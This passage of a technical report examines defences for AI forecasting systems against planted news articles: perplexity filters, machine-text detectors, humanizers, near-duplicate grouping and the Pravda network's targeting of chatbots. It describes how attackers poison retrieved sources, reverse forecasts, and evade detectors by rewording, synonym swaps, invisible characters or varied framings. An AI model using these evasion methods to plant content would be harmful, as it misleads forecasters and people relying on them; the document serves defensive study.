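| Tests applied | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
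|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the halves | 89% | 65% | 71% |
| Perplexity of the halves, closeness to the question | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Perplexity of the whole text, closeness to the question | 81% | 58% | 74% |

Splitting the text clearly helped, but the perplexity tests alone missed 11 to 35% of the planted texts. The full system caught more than 90% only when it also checked how closely each text matched the question. For a forecaster, that check could wrongly flag the most useful genuine articles, since they may also match the question closely.

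The false positive rates are hard to believe. The full system reportedly flagged only 3%, 4% and 10% of genuine texts on the three collections, while a version with just two of its three tests (the difference between the halves and closeness to the question) flagged 40%, 46% and 43%. The full system flags a text that fails any one test, so adding a test can't reduce the number of genuine texts it flags. Cheng and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and anyone deploying the system would need to measure the rate again before relying on it.

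They also report two adaptive attacks, one in which GPT-4 reworded the planted texts and one in which people rewrote them by hand. The full system still caught 92 to 96% of the GPT-4 versions and 98 to 99% of the human ones. These are useful tests of different writing styles, but neither attacker used the filter's scores to decide what to change, so the experiments didn't test the half-by-half method against an attacker who keeps revising a text until it passes. Both attacks also faced all three tests at once, so the results don't show how the perplexity tests would have done alone.

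The method has a more basic weakness against planted news. It treats low perplexity in both halves of a text as a sign that the text is genuine, but Lu and Zhang found low perplexity in articles written by a language model. An evenly fluent planted article would probably pass both perplexity tests. Genuine articles can be uneven, for example when a company announcement opens with unexpected news and closes with the company's standard description of itself.

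### Genuine news at both ends

The most predictable genuine texts are often official ones. A central bank may announce its interest rate in nearly the same words each time, and a news agency's brief on share prices may follow a template in which only the figures change. Suppose a notice has 100 tokens. Ninety belong to standard phrases and have a probability of 0.9 each, and ten belong to new figures or names and have a probability of 0.05 each. The average natural log of these probabilities is −0.39, so the perplexity is about 1.5, lower than the median of 2.9 for Lu and Zhang's planted articles. The perplexity is low because the predictable tokens far outnumber the ten that contain the news.

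Texts at the other end are full of details that a model can't predict. Lists of candidates, tables of results and reports with many unfamiliar place names could have high perplexity, as could a badly extracted web page with menus mixed into the article. A filter that removes texts at both ends could discard the election commission's list of candidates along with the scrambled attack text.

An overall false positive rate can hide these losses. If official notices and short agency reports make up 4% of the sample, a filter could remove all of them and still have a false positive rate of 5%. These may be the most valuable documents for a forecaster, since a statistics office's release or a court's notice can settle a question.

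A deployer can reduce the problem by measuring the false positive rate for each kind of text and setting a separate cut-off for each. The program then has to identify the kind of text. If it judges by style, an attacker can write the planted article as an official notice to get the more lenient cut-off. It is safer to apply that cut-off only to pages fetched from a verified official domain. The ordinary cut-off would still apply to unofficial sources with formulaic writing, such as a small local paper that prints council decisions in a fixed format.

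## Detectors of machine-written text

A machine-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors start from the same token probabilities as a perplexity filter but correct for how predictable the passage is. Others are trained on large collections of human and machine writing, and the best of these are now very accurate on unedited text. But newspapers publish machine-written articles about real events, and people can write false articles themselves, so even a perfect detector would make mistakes if used to filter out planted articles.

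### Binoculars

A language model's text can have high perplexity if somebody asked for something odd. *VietBinoculars* (2025) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. The detector has only the answer, without the request, so the unusual pairing raises the perplexity and the text seems human.

Binoculars, the method introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), corrects for this with a second model:

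1. The program works out the log-perplexity, which is the logarithm of the text's perplexity under the first model.
2. The second model reads the same text and makes its own predictions. Its average surprise at the first model's predictions is the log cross-perplexity, which shows how hard the passage is to predict, whatever words the writer chose.
3. The program divides the log-perplexity by the log cross-perplexity.
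4. If the result is below a cut-off, the text counts as machine-written.

In symbols,

score = Σ log p₁(actual token) / Σ Σ p₁(v) log p₂(v)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities, the outer sums run over the positions in the text, and v runs over all possible tokens. The usual pair is Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, which *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) also used.

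Suppose that at every position both models give one word a probability of 0.8 and another a probability of 0.2. The log cross-perplexity is then 0.50. A writer who uses the likelier word nine times out of ten gets a log-perplexity of 0.36 and a score of 0.72. One who uses it seven times out of ten gets a log-perplexity of 0.64 and a score of 1.28. An unusual subject makes the next word harder for both models to predict, which raises both the log-perplexity and the log cross-perplexity. The score is the ratio of the two, so it changes much less than the perplexity does.

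The correction may not stop formulaic news from looking machine-written. Suppose that, for the 100-token official notice in the perplexity example, both models assign a probability of 0.9 to each of the 90 standard tokens and 0.1 to a single alternative, and treat each of the ten new tokens as one of 20 equally likely options. The score is 0.67, which looks even more machine-like than 0.72, because the notice always follows its template while the models' probabilities allow for occasional deviations.

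### Probability curvature

Changing a few words in a machine-written text usually makes it less probable, because the model had already chosen likely words. In human writing, a change is about as likely to raise the probability as to lower it. *SPADE* (2026) describes machine text as lying at a local maximum of probability, and "curvature" refers to how steeply the probability falls around the text.

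DetectGPT, the first method of this kind, has another model produce altered versions of the text and measures how far the probability drops. Fast-DetectGPT gets a similar measurement without writing any altered versions:

1. A model reads the text once and gives every possible next token a probability at each position.
2. The program uses these probabilities to work out what log-probability the text would have, on average, if the model redrew each token and left the preceding words alone. It also works out the standard deviation.
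3. It compares the real text with this average:

score = (log p(text) − average) / standard deviation

A high score suggests machine writing. In the example with two words at each position, a text of 100 tokens that uses the likelier word 90% of the time scores 2.5. A text of 25 tokens with the same share of likelier words scores only 1.25, because fewer tokens provide less evidence. Shill and Nandi (2026) observed this effect in practice in *Attacking Only Half the Data*. With the cut-off set to flag 1% of human texts, Fast-DetectGPT caught 72% of machine texts at full length but only 32% after they were cut to 50 words. Binoculars was about equally accurate at every length.

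Both methods rely on a model's preference for likely words, so a model that chooses its words more randomly is harder to detect. In the two-word example, a model that drew each word in proportion to its probability would use the more likely one 80% of the time and get a Binoculars score of 1. Shill and Nandi found that Binoculars separated ChatGPT's text from human text perfectly, with an AUC of 1. On randomly sampled text from MPT, an older model without chat training, the AUC was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Lu and Zhang got past the perplexity filter with the same kind of randomness.

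### Trained classifiers

Developers can train a classifier to detect machine text without a theory of how it differs from human text. They collect human writing, often from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and generate machine examples with language models. A network trained on both estimates the probability that a text is machine-written, and the developers set a cut-off using human texts left out of training.

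Pangram is a commercial detector of machine-written text. Its current version, Pangram 4, estimates what shares of a text are machine-written, machine-assisted and human-written. *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) counted a text as machine-written when the machine-written share plus half the machine-assisted share was at least 50%.

Rajendhran and colleagues also trained an open classifier, ProseLens, on about 842,000 web documents that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled. Running it costs about $0.0005 per document, or a cent for 20 articles. The researchers compared it with Pangram and other detectors on many sets of text. They ran Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and Pangram at their published cut-offs. The middle column covers machine-written texts that were later altered, for example by paraphrasing or adding odd characters.

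| Detector | Machine texts caught | Altered machine texts caught | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4 | 97.3% | 94.9% | 0.3% |
| ProseLens | 98.9% | 90.6% | 0.7% |
| EditLens-3B (an open classifier) | 81.8% | 58.3% | 0.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 75.3% | 67.5% | 23.0% |
| Binoculars | 40.3% | 29.1% | 1.0% |

Pangram gave the team research credits, and ProseLens was trained on Pangram's labels, so this is not an entirely independent test of Pangram. However, the labels were not used to score the outside test sets, and the gap between Pangram and Binoculars is so large that a choice of tests favoring Pangram is unlikely to explain it.

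A watermark would give more direct evidence. The company running a language model can slightly favour certain words in a secret pattern, and a program given the pattern can test for it. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, point out that this needs the cooperation of whoever runs the model. An attacker can use an open model without a watermark, or reword the text until the pattern fades, so watermarks would mostly identify people with no reason to hide their use of AI.

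### Rewritten text

Perrone and Romano tested how well detectors work on rewritten text. For each of 1,800 human texts (news stories, fiction and web pages), four small open models each wrote their own text on the same subject, rewrote it, and rewrote the human original. The detectors' cut-offs allowed 1% of the human originals to be flagged. Rajendhran and colleagues later ran Pangram on the same benchmark, and it flagged none of the human originals.

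| Detector | Written by a model | Model text, rewritten by the model | Human text, rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Pangram 4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 53.3% |

Binoculars did far better in Perrone and Romano's test than in Rajendhran and colleagues' comparison. Perrone and Romano gave it two advantages by setting the cut-off to suit their own texts and by using four generators with fewer than 10 billion parameters each. A deployer can also tune the cut-off, using genuine news, but has no control over which model an attacker uses.

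The last column, machine-rewritten human text, is difficult for a filter because it includes both honest and malicious articles. A reporter might have a model polish a story, while an attacker might have a model reword a genuine article around one altered fact. A filter using Pangram would reject more of the attackers' articles than one using Binoculars, but also more of the reporters' articles.

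Pangram is sensitive even to light editing by a model. In another test by Rajendhran and colleagues, it flagged 55% of human essays after a model made minor corrections, and 94% after a model rewrote them without changing the content.

Most robustness tests alter only the machine texts and compare them with unaltered human writing, but human writing also passes through translation programs, grammar checkers and website software. Shill and Nandi applied eleven kinds of alteration to both, using 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from RAID, a public benchmark. For each of nine detectors, they set the cut-off to flag 1% of the unaltered human texts and then kept it fixed.

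Paraphrasing the texts with DIPPER reduced Binoculars' detection rate only from 74% to 68%, but raised the share of human texts it flagged from 1% to 14%. Before paraphrasing, a machine text was 74 times as likely to be flagged as a human one, and afterwards only about five times as likely. For one version of Fast-DetectGPT, the detection rate fell from 69% to 59% and the share of human texts flagged rose from 1% to 20%. DIPPER is itself a language model and leaves its own style in the texts it rewrites, including the human ones.

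Replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms instead cut Binoculars' detection rate to 30% and Fast-DetectGPT's to 22%, while both flagged hardly any human texts. Synonyms are usually less likely than the words they replace, so they make text look more human to a detector that relies on probabilities. Detection rates fell much less for the two trained classifiers in the study, though these were old and had caught only about a quarter of the machine texts before the words were replaced.

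Invisible characters did the most damage. Binoculars flagged 62% of the human-written texts containing them as machine-written. Removing the characters before scoring restored every detector to its original accuracy, so a deployer should always do this. If the article carries a C2PA credential, the program should check it before cleaning the text, because the plain-text version of the credential also consists of invisible characters.

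The texts date from 2024, so the exact rates may differ for newer models.

### Humanizers

Humanizers are tools that reword machine text to get it past detectors. Rajendhran and colleagues put together seven test sets with both ordinary machine texts and versions that a humanizer or another attack had altered. Pangram detected an average of 99.7% of the ordinary texts and 94.7% of the altered ones, while the open classifier EditLens detected 95.7% and 53.1%. The gap was widest on about 7,700 essays rewritten by one commercial humanizer, of which Pangram caught 94% and EditLens 5%.

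Pangram's misses were mostly short texts. It caught 99.9% of the humanized essays with at least 500 words and 85% of the shorter ones. This matters for screening news because Zhang and Stadie's planted articles were 300 to 500 words long. Pangram caught only 79% of a small set of 200 humanized peer reviews.

Commercial detectors as a group look weaker. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) used a public leaderboard from October 2026 that runs 33 machine-written texts through 11 commercial humanizers and scores the results with seven commercial detectors. The detectors' average estimate that a text was human ranged from 0.13 for the least successful humanizer to 0.96 for the most successful, and was at least 0.6 for nine of the eleven. One detector can do well even when the average is poor, so this doesn't contradict Pangram's results, but a deployer can't assume that a paid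 detector will recognize humanized text.

Humanizers often damage the facts. The 11 tools changed or dropped at least one number, date or name in 11% to 58% of the documents that contained any. Changing the name of the company or the date of the event might spoil a planted article. But an open humanizer that Wang and colleagues tested on US government texts kept at least 97% of the numbers and names, and an attacker with one article to place can easily check it for errors.

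The same study found that Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT can fail even without a humanizer. Wang and colleagues took 92 passages from US federal agencies and had models rewrite them in stiff, abstract prose. Binoculars distinguished the rewrites from the originals with an AUC of 0.54, and Fast-DetectGPT with an AUC of 0.57. For the 38 passages that models from 2026 rewrote, the AUCs were 0.37 and 0.39, meaning that both detectors tended to rate the rewrites as more human than the originals. They could not explain this result, but they ruled out line breaks.

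These passages were rewritten human texts, which are hard for both detectors anyway, and the prompt asked for an exaggerated style. Still, a central bank statement reworded by a model resembles what an attacker might plant. Jev, a general-purpose model, did much better when Wang and colleagues asked it who had written each passage, with an AUC of 0.94. But at its natural cut-off it also labelled 24% of the original agency texts, which forecasters need, as machine-written.

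### Scores of planted forecasting articles

Zhang and Stadie ran a Binoculars-type detector, built from two small versions of GPT-2, directly on their planted forecasting articles and compared the scores with those of genuine passages from the same archives. Of 230 articles drafted for prediction-market questions, 226 scored within the range of genuine news. For stock questions, the share within that range was 75%, 56%, 59% and 66% in the four periods studied.

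A filter that rejected everything outside the range would therefore have caught about 2% of the market articles and 25 to 44% of the stock articles. Cohere's Command A wrote nearly all the stock articles, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the market articles after reading five genuine passages about each question. Either the newer model or the genuine passages could explain why fewer market articles fell outside the range.

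Zhang and Stadie did not use the detector to choose their articles, because this would have kept only the most human-looking ones. In a separate style check, they rejected articles that differed noticeably from genuine news in features such as sentence length and the density of numbers. This may have made the remaining articles somewhat harder to detect. However, a pair of larger and newer models might have detected more than GPT-2 did.

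Neither they nor Lu and Zhang tried a trained classifier. Judging by its results on other unedited text, Pangram would probably catch most planted articles that a model wrote from scratch. But it would also remove articles that were not planted.

### Machine-written news about real events

In August 2026, Pangram labelled a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. According to Rajendhran and colleagues, Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI." The newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece as Druckenmiller's genuine view. If both were being truthful, the detector was right, but a filter that dropped the article would have discarded an investor's genuine opinion of the bond market.

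Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 4.0% as mixed, meaning that some passages looked human-written and others didn't. The team checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only 5 disclosed the use of AI.

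Pangram's reported false positive rate on news, about 0.001%, is the share of human-written articles it wrongly flags. A deployer looking for planted articles cares instead about the share of genuine articles it flags, including machine-written ones. For these newspapers, that share would have been about 9% even if Pangram had made no mistakes.

The authors have close ties to Pangram. Maryland Today's *AI use in newspapers is widespread, uneven and rarely disclosed* lists four of them as working with the company, which benefits from findings that AI use is common and that its product can detect it. Three of the other authors also worked on *IDEALENS*. To check Pangram's results, the team ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. It matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels, partly because the two detectors treat mixed articles differently. The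 true share of machine-written news could therefore be somewhat lower than 9%. This makes no difference to a deployer who filters with Pangram, because the filter removes whatever Pangram flags, rightly or wrongly.

Machine writing is some evidence of inaccuracy. The 2026 conference version of the audit by Russell and colleagues reports that AI-generated articles were 8.2 times as likely as human-written ones to contain hallucinated claims. But if 1% of human-written articles contained one, only about 8% of AI-generated articles would. A hallucinated claim may also be a minor detail unrelated to the forecasting question.

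Many of the flagged articles are based on real reporting. Of those with a quotation of more than 50 words, 76% had at least one such quotation that Pangram judged to be human-written. For example, an AI-generated article in a local Arkansas paper about a grant for an arts centre included an authentic statement from the university official in charge. The audit also found an outlet called the Argonaut whose articles were all AI-generated and whose reporters appeared to be invented, and Pangram gives its articles the same label as the Arkansas one.

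A detector is most useful if planted articles are much more likely than genuine ones to be machine-written. If a search returns one machine-written planted article and ten genuine articles, a detector that catches 95% of machine-written planted articles and flags 9% of genuine ones removes about one of each on average. The 9% figure is from 2025, and newspapers have probably used more AI since then, so the detector would now remove more genuine articles.

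### Why local news suffers most

Small newspapers lose a larger share of their articles. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% at larger ones. Russell and colleagues suggest that large newspapers have stricter editorial rules and that local ones turn to AI because they have fewer resources. The gap is narrower if each newspaper counts equally, with averages of 8.5% and 5.0%. Circulation figures were available for only about half of the newspapers and mostly date from 2019.

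The owner, subject and language matter even more than size. Pangram flagged 21% of articles at Boone Newsmedia, which owns many small-town papers, but less than 2% at several other chains. It flagged 28% of weather articles but only 4% of those on war and conflict. A filter would therefore do more harm on a question about rainfall than on one about a ceasefire.

The share was 31% for articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8% for articles in English. Machine translation might account for some of the difference, although Russell and colleagues found in a small check that human-written articles still counted as human after translation.

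Pangram also misses machine-written text in some languages. Rajendhran and colleagues had a model write web pages in 24 languages from one-line descriptions. Pangram caught all of the German and Spanish pages, 69% of the Tamil, 3% of the Yoruba and none of the Amharic. It would therefore let through a machine-written Amharic article about an Ethiopian election.

On a smaller sample covering all 24 languages, translating the pages into English before scoring them raised Pangram's detection rate from 79% to 100%, but Pangram also flagged 2% of the translated human pages, up from none. For pages that a model had written from a person's detailed outline, as a reporter with notes might have it do, translation raised the share flagged from 51% to 97%.

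### Fabrications written by people

A detector can't catch a false article that a person wrote. People presumably wrote the false Avon takeover offer of 2015 and the fake Litecoin press release of 2021, since both came before ChatGPT. Language models make it easier to produce hundreds of articles, but an attacker who wants to reverse one forecast may need only a single article of a few hundred words, which a person can write in an hour or two.

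An attacker can have a model invent a story and still evade detectors by having a person write it from an outline. Rajendhran and colleagues had 17 people write 50 short stories from outlines of machine-written ones, without seeing the originals. Pangram flagged every original but only 8% of the new versions, and EditLens flagged none of the new versions.

Rajendhran and colleagues' main system, IdeaLens, is meant to close this gap by judging a text's ideas instead of its wording. It reduces the text to an outline and estimates whether a person or a model came up with the content. It flagged 68% of the 50 human-written stories. By design, it flagged far fewer of the texts that a model wrote from a person's full outline, only 7%. An attacker who invents a bankruptcy and has a model write it up also supplies the content, so a filter based on IdeaLens would tend to pass the planted article that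 Pangram would catch.

A deployer who uses a detector should therefore look for a second source when it flags an article, but should not give an article more weight for passing. Otherwise, a human-written hoax would count for more than a local paper's accurate, AI-assisted report.

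## Near-duplicate and coordinated articles

A second article confirms the first only if its author got the story from a different source. A deployer can look for copies by comparing the retrieved articles with one another, and this works whether a person or a machine wrote them. But newspapers copy a lot of honest news, so matching text doesn't prove deception, and an attacker can avoid matches by telling one invented story in several ways that share little text.

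### Matching the text

The usual method breaks each article into shingles, which are overlapping runs of a few words. It then divides the number of shingles that two articles share by the number of different shingles in both together. The result is their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here are three sentences to compare using three-word shingles:

- **A:** The central bank raised its main rate on Tuesday.
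- **B:** The central bank raised its main rate on Thursday.
- **C:** Policymakers at the central bank lifted the benchmark rate on Tuesday.

A and B have seven shingles each and share six, so their similarity is 6/8, or 0.75. A and C share only "the central bank" and "rate on Tuesday" out of 14 different shingles, so their similarity is 0.14. A program would treat B as a copy of A, although B gives a different day, and miss C, which reports the same news as A.

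A forecaster that has retrieved 20 articles can compare all 190 pairs directly. The owner of an archive needs a shortcut, because 200,000 articles form about 20 billion pairs. The standard one is MinHash:

1. A hash function gives every shingle a random-looking number, and the program keeps only the smallest number in each article.
2. The program repeats this with other hash functions, perhaps 64 in all, so that each article becomes a short list of numbers.
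3. The share of positions at which two lists agree is an estimate of the articles' Jaccard similarity.
4. To avoid checking every pair, the program cuts the lists into bands and compares only articles that agree on a whole band.

The estimate works because every shingle in the two articles combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The articles have the same smallest number exactly when both contain that shingle, which happens with probability J. With 16 bands of four numbers, the program would compare 89% of pairs with a similarity of 0.6 but about 3% of pairs with a similarity of 0.2.

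Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how well this works on news. They used five-word shingles and linked articles from different outlets if their similarity was at least 0.6. They edited 200 articles the way newspapers edit agency reports, removing the credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these to the originals. When three language models reworded the same articles, the program linked none of the reworded versions to the originals.

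### Reworded copies

An embedding model turns a passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives*, Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric (2025) used such a model to sort 29 million articles from 4,076 news sites into 146,212 stories. They split the articles into passages of up to 100 words and grouped passages with similar lists.

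Grouping articles by embedding similarity sorts them by topic, so ten independent reports of an earthquake land in the same group as ten copies of one report. Metales and colleagues found that embedding models rated independent reports of an event nearly as similar to the original article as reworded copies were. With cut-offs that flagged 5% of a set of comparison articles, the models caught between 46% and 75% of the reworded copies.

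They got better results by counting new details. Rewording usually leaves the names and figures alone, whereas a reporter who has made separate inquiries tends to add some. For a later article that resembles an earlier one, they calculate

novelty = details missing from the earlier article / all details in the later article

where the details are names, dates, figures and quotations. If eight of a later article's ten details were already in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. Anything below 0.4 counts as a copy.

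The test caught 81 to 91% of the reworded copies, depending on which model had written them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught 74% when the rewriting model also invented names and quotations. But it caught only 11 of 63 articles that journalists had based on the same source as another outlet's article, because journalists usually add their own details. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied", since both contain the same names.

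### How much honest news is copied

Metales and colleagues ran the shingle method on 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. It linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and so missed many copies, and because reworded copies did not count.

The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52, both outlets had run the same news agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner, and in 22, one had licensed the piece through syndication. Eight pairs reproduced a press release, and one involved a site that republishes other outlets' articles. An AI assistant drafted these labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed in every case on whether the pair was a real copy.

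The other 27 pairs matched because they shared boilerplate, such as login pages and report templates, and were not copies. Comparing the articles after deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 of them removed most of these errors, and 97% of the remaining links were correct.

The earliest article in a group of copies was most often on Reuters or on a site carrying Associated Press or Canadian Press stories. A filter that treated copying as suspicious would therefore remove a lot of agency news, which is some of the most useful material for a forecaster.

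### How models respond to copies

Copies matter because some models treat each one as further confirmation. Metales and colleagues made up 80 false claims about invented people, gave four models one or more reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of claims that each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
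|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, with a note that they reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, were much more likely to accept a claim when three outlets had printed the same text, and the note did not significantly change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim given three copies than given one report, but it accepted the claim every time when given three differently worded reports, which an attacker can easily produce.

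The note did work on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it may have made the model too skeptical. With the note, the model accepted none of the false claims, compared with 64% when it saw a single report, but it also rejected true claims about invented people. When it could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note. A label saying that several reports share a source could therefore make a model ignore genuine news agency stories, unless the model can express doubt.

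A false article may mislead newer models without being repeated. Zhang and Stadie took 83 stock questions on which the model's forecast without false articles was confident and opposite to the one the attacker wanted. They placed either one false article or three versions of it at the top of the passages the model read. Either way, 76% of the forecasts reversed. Removing near-duplicates won't help if one article has the same effect as three.

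### Deleting a group or counting it as one source

A program that finds a group of copies can delete the whole group or keep one article from it. Deleting the group makes sense for a known spam network, but as a general rule it would discard news of a court decision because ten newspapers had printed the same agency report. It would also let an attacker hide a genuine article from the forecaster by publishing copies of it.

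Counting the group as one source avoids both problems. It stops an attacker from gaining weight by repeating an article, but still leaves one planted article for the forecaster to read. In Lu and Zhang's tests, one planted article reversed about three quarters as many forecasts as five did, so even a perfect duplicate filter would have left most of the attack's effect.

The earliest version is a reasonable default representative if the program goes by crawl dates rather than printed dates, since an attacker can print any date on a planted article. Where versions disagree on a name or figure, as sentences A and B do about the day, the program should keep both and flag the difference. Otherwise it might keep an altered copy and discard the original.

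Metales and colleagues tested this approach by inserting true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles. Their program grouped the articles using both shingles and the novelty test. The model phi4 then judged each claim using either all the articles or one from each group. The table shows the share of false claims phi4 accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports | One report per group |
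|---|---|---|
| Copies | 57% | 9% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two articles written separately | 62% | 61% |

The result for plain copies is somewhat inflated because the researchers had found those copies with the same shingle method. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. Grouping reduced the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by only 2.4 percentage points, but it reduced Llama 3.2's share by 10 points because repetition had also been increasing its acceptance of true claims.

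A single missed copy can look like a second source. If the program catches each of ten copies 92% of the time and its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one. In practice, the misses were concentrated in a few articles. When phi4 reworded 20 articles ten times each, the novelty test missed at least one version of only three articles, whereas independent misses would have affected about nine.

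### Signs of common ownership

Outlets whose articles do not match may still be connected if they share an owner, a registrar or a server, link mainly to one another, or publish on the same unusual subject within minutes of each other. Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Sister newspapers link to one another, for example, and many newsrooms cover a president's resignation at the same time. Lazzaroni and colleagues describe identical text appearing at several outlets at the same time as a marker of coordinated deception, but note that searching for it also finds legitimate syndication.

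Research on social media has run into the same difficulty. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a review of 125 papers, points out that people with very different motives use the same techniques, so its definition of coordination includes protest movements as well as disinformation campaigns.

Hanley and colleagues used publication patterns to find a large network of news sites. For each story, they listed the sites that covered it in order of date. They then used an algorithm called NETINF to search for the set of connections between sites that best explains the order across all the stories, on the assumption that each site picked up a given story from exactly one other site. Finally, they looked for groups of closely connected sites.

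One group consisted of 338 sites that appeared to be local newspapers, with names such as southindynews.com and northalaskanews.com. The researchers found from registration records that the sites all used the same registrar, and traced them to one company, Metric Media. The sites largely repeated the same text, much of it generated by software. A forecaster that found a claim on 30 of them would have only one source for it, though the claim might still be true.

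NETINF needs many shared stories to find a pattern, and the researchers started from existing lists of news sites, so the method doesn't help with three websites that an attacker set up last week. Its definition of copying is also loose. The average delay between a story and its supposed copy was 38 days, so many of the "copies" were probably later coverage of a long-running subject.

### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

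Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, look at what sources get wrong. Two careful sources will often agree because they are both right, but they will rarely make the same mistake independently. If each source is wrong with probability e and there are n equally likely wrong answers, the chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is

e²/n if they work independently

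c × e + (1 − c) × e²/n if one copies a share c of its answers from the other

Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. A shared wrong answer is then about 40 times as likely if one source copies the other (0.161 against 0.004). A shared correct answer is only 1.2 times as likely (0.768 against 0.64), so it is very weak evidence of copying.

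This could expose colluding sites that give the same false answers to many questions. But the program has to use those same sources to determine which answers are false, so it can identify the wrong answers as false when colluding sites outnumber honest ones. Hwang and colleagues' voting method has the same weakness. The program may then label the honest sites as the copiers. It also has almost nothing to compare when a site has published only one relevant article.

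### The Pravda network

Grouping can catch some of the copying in a large operation such as the Pravda network, but not all of it. According to NewsGuard findings summarised in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 websites, which produce no original content and republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. About 40 of the sites are in Russian, and shingles can't match a Russian article with its English translation.

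In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. It believed the network was mainly trying to influence AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a US non-profit, the American Sunlight Project, had reached a similar conclusion.

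The peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of those citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that only Pravda's stories covered. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

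The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between such figures. The Global Disinformation Index got a rate of about 70% in October 2026 by asking about topics that almost only Kremlin-aligned sites covered. The think tank Demos tested five models on lurid claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* reports that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52% rejected them in some way. Neither audit was specifically about Pravda, so they don't establish how much influence that network has.

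The evidence that the network targets AI systems is stronger than the evidence that it has changed what models learn. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that by November 2025, Common Crawl, a public web archive used to train many models, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. The main English site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. But DFRLab could not check whether a model had learned from them, because the model it tested had a training cut-off of December 2023, before most of the pages existed.

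Deliberate targeting and data voids are compatible explanations. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids, and Lawfare also treats both as causes. An operator may flood the web hoping to reach AI systems, and succeed mostly where nobody else has written anything. Counting the 150 sites as one source would keep them from outweighing a genuine report, but that doesn't help in a data void, where there is no genuine report.

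### One invented event, several stories

Zhang and Stadie measured what an attacker gains by publishing more articles. For 75 stock questions, they added one, two, four or eight articles about the same invented event to the archive. Each extra article paraphrased the first. A forecaster that searched once retrieved at least one of them in 21% of runs with one article and 28% with eight. The gain was limited because the paraphrases mostly matched the same queries.

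Varying the framing of the articles worked much better than repeating it. For 44 questions, Zhang and Stadie had the event written up from four angles: the company's earnings, its competitors, its share price and the wider economy. Four articles with the same framing reached the forecaster in 25% of runs, no more often than a single article, while four with different framings reached it in 59%. The reversal rate rose from 26% to 42%, but with so few questions this increase could be due to chance.

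They did not run a duplicate filter on these articles, but text matching would probably struggle with them. Suppose the invented event is a fraud investigation at a carmaker. One article reports that the company may delay its results, another names three rivals that could gain customers, and a third discusses the effect on exports. These articles would share few shingles. Each would contain names and figures that the others lack, so the novelty test could misclassify them as independent reporting. Embeddings might also put them in separate groups, since Hanley and colleagues' system is designed to separate related stories about different events.

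To recognise that all three depend on the same investigation, a program would have to match the claimed event instead of the text:

1. It would extract the events that each article reports, including who did what and when.
2. It would decide which descriptions refer to the same event, even if one is vaguer or uses a different name.
3. It would record how each article claims to know about the event, such as from a court document, a witness or another outlet.

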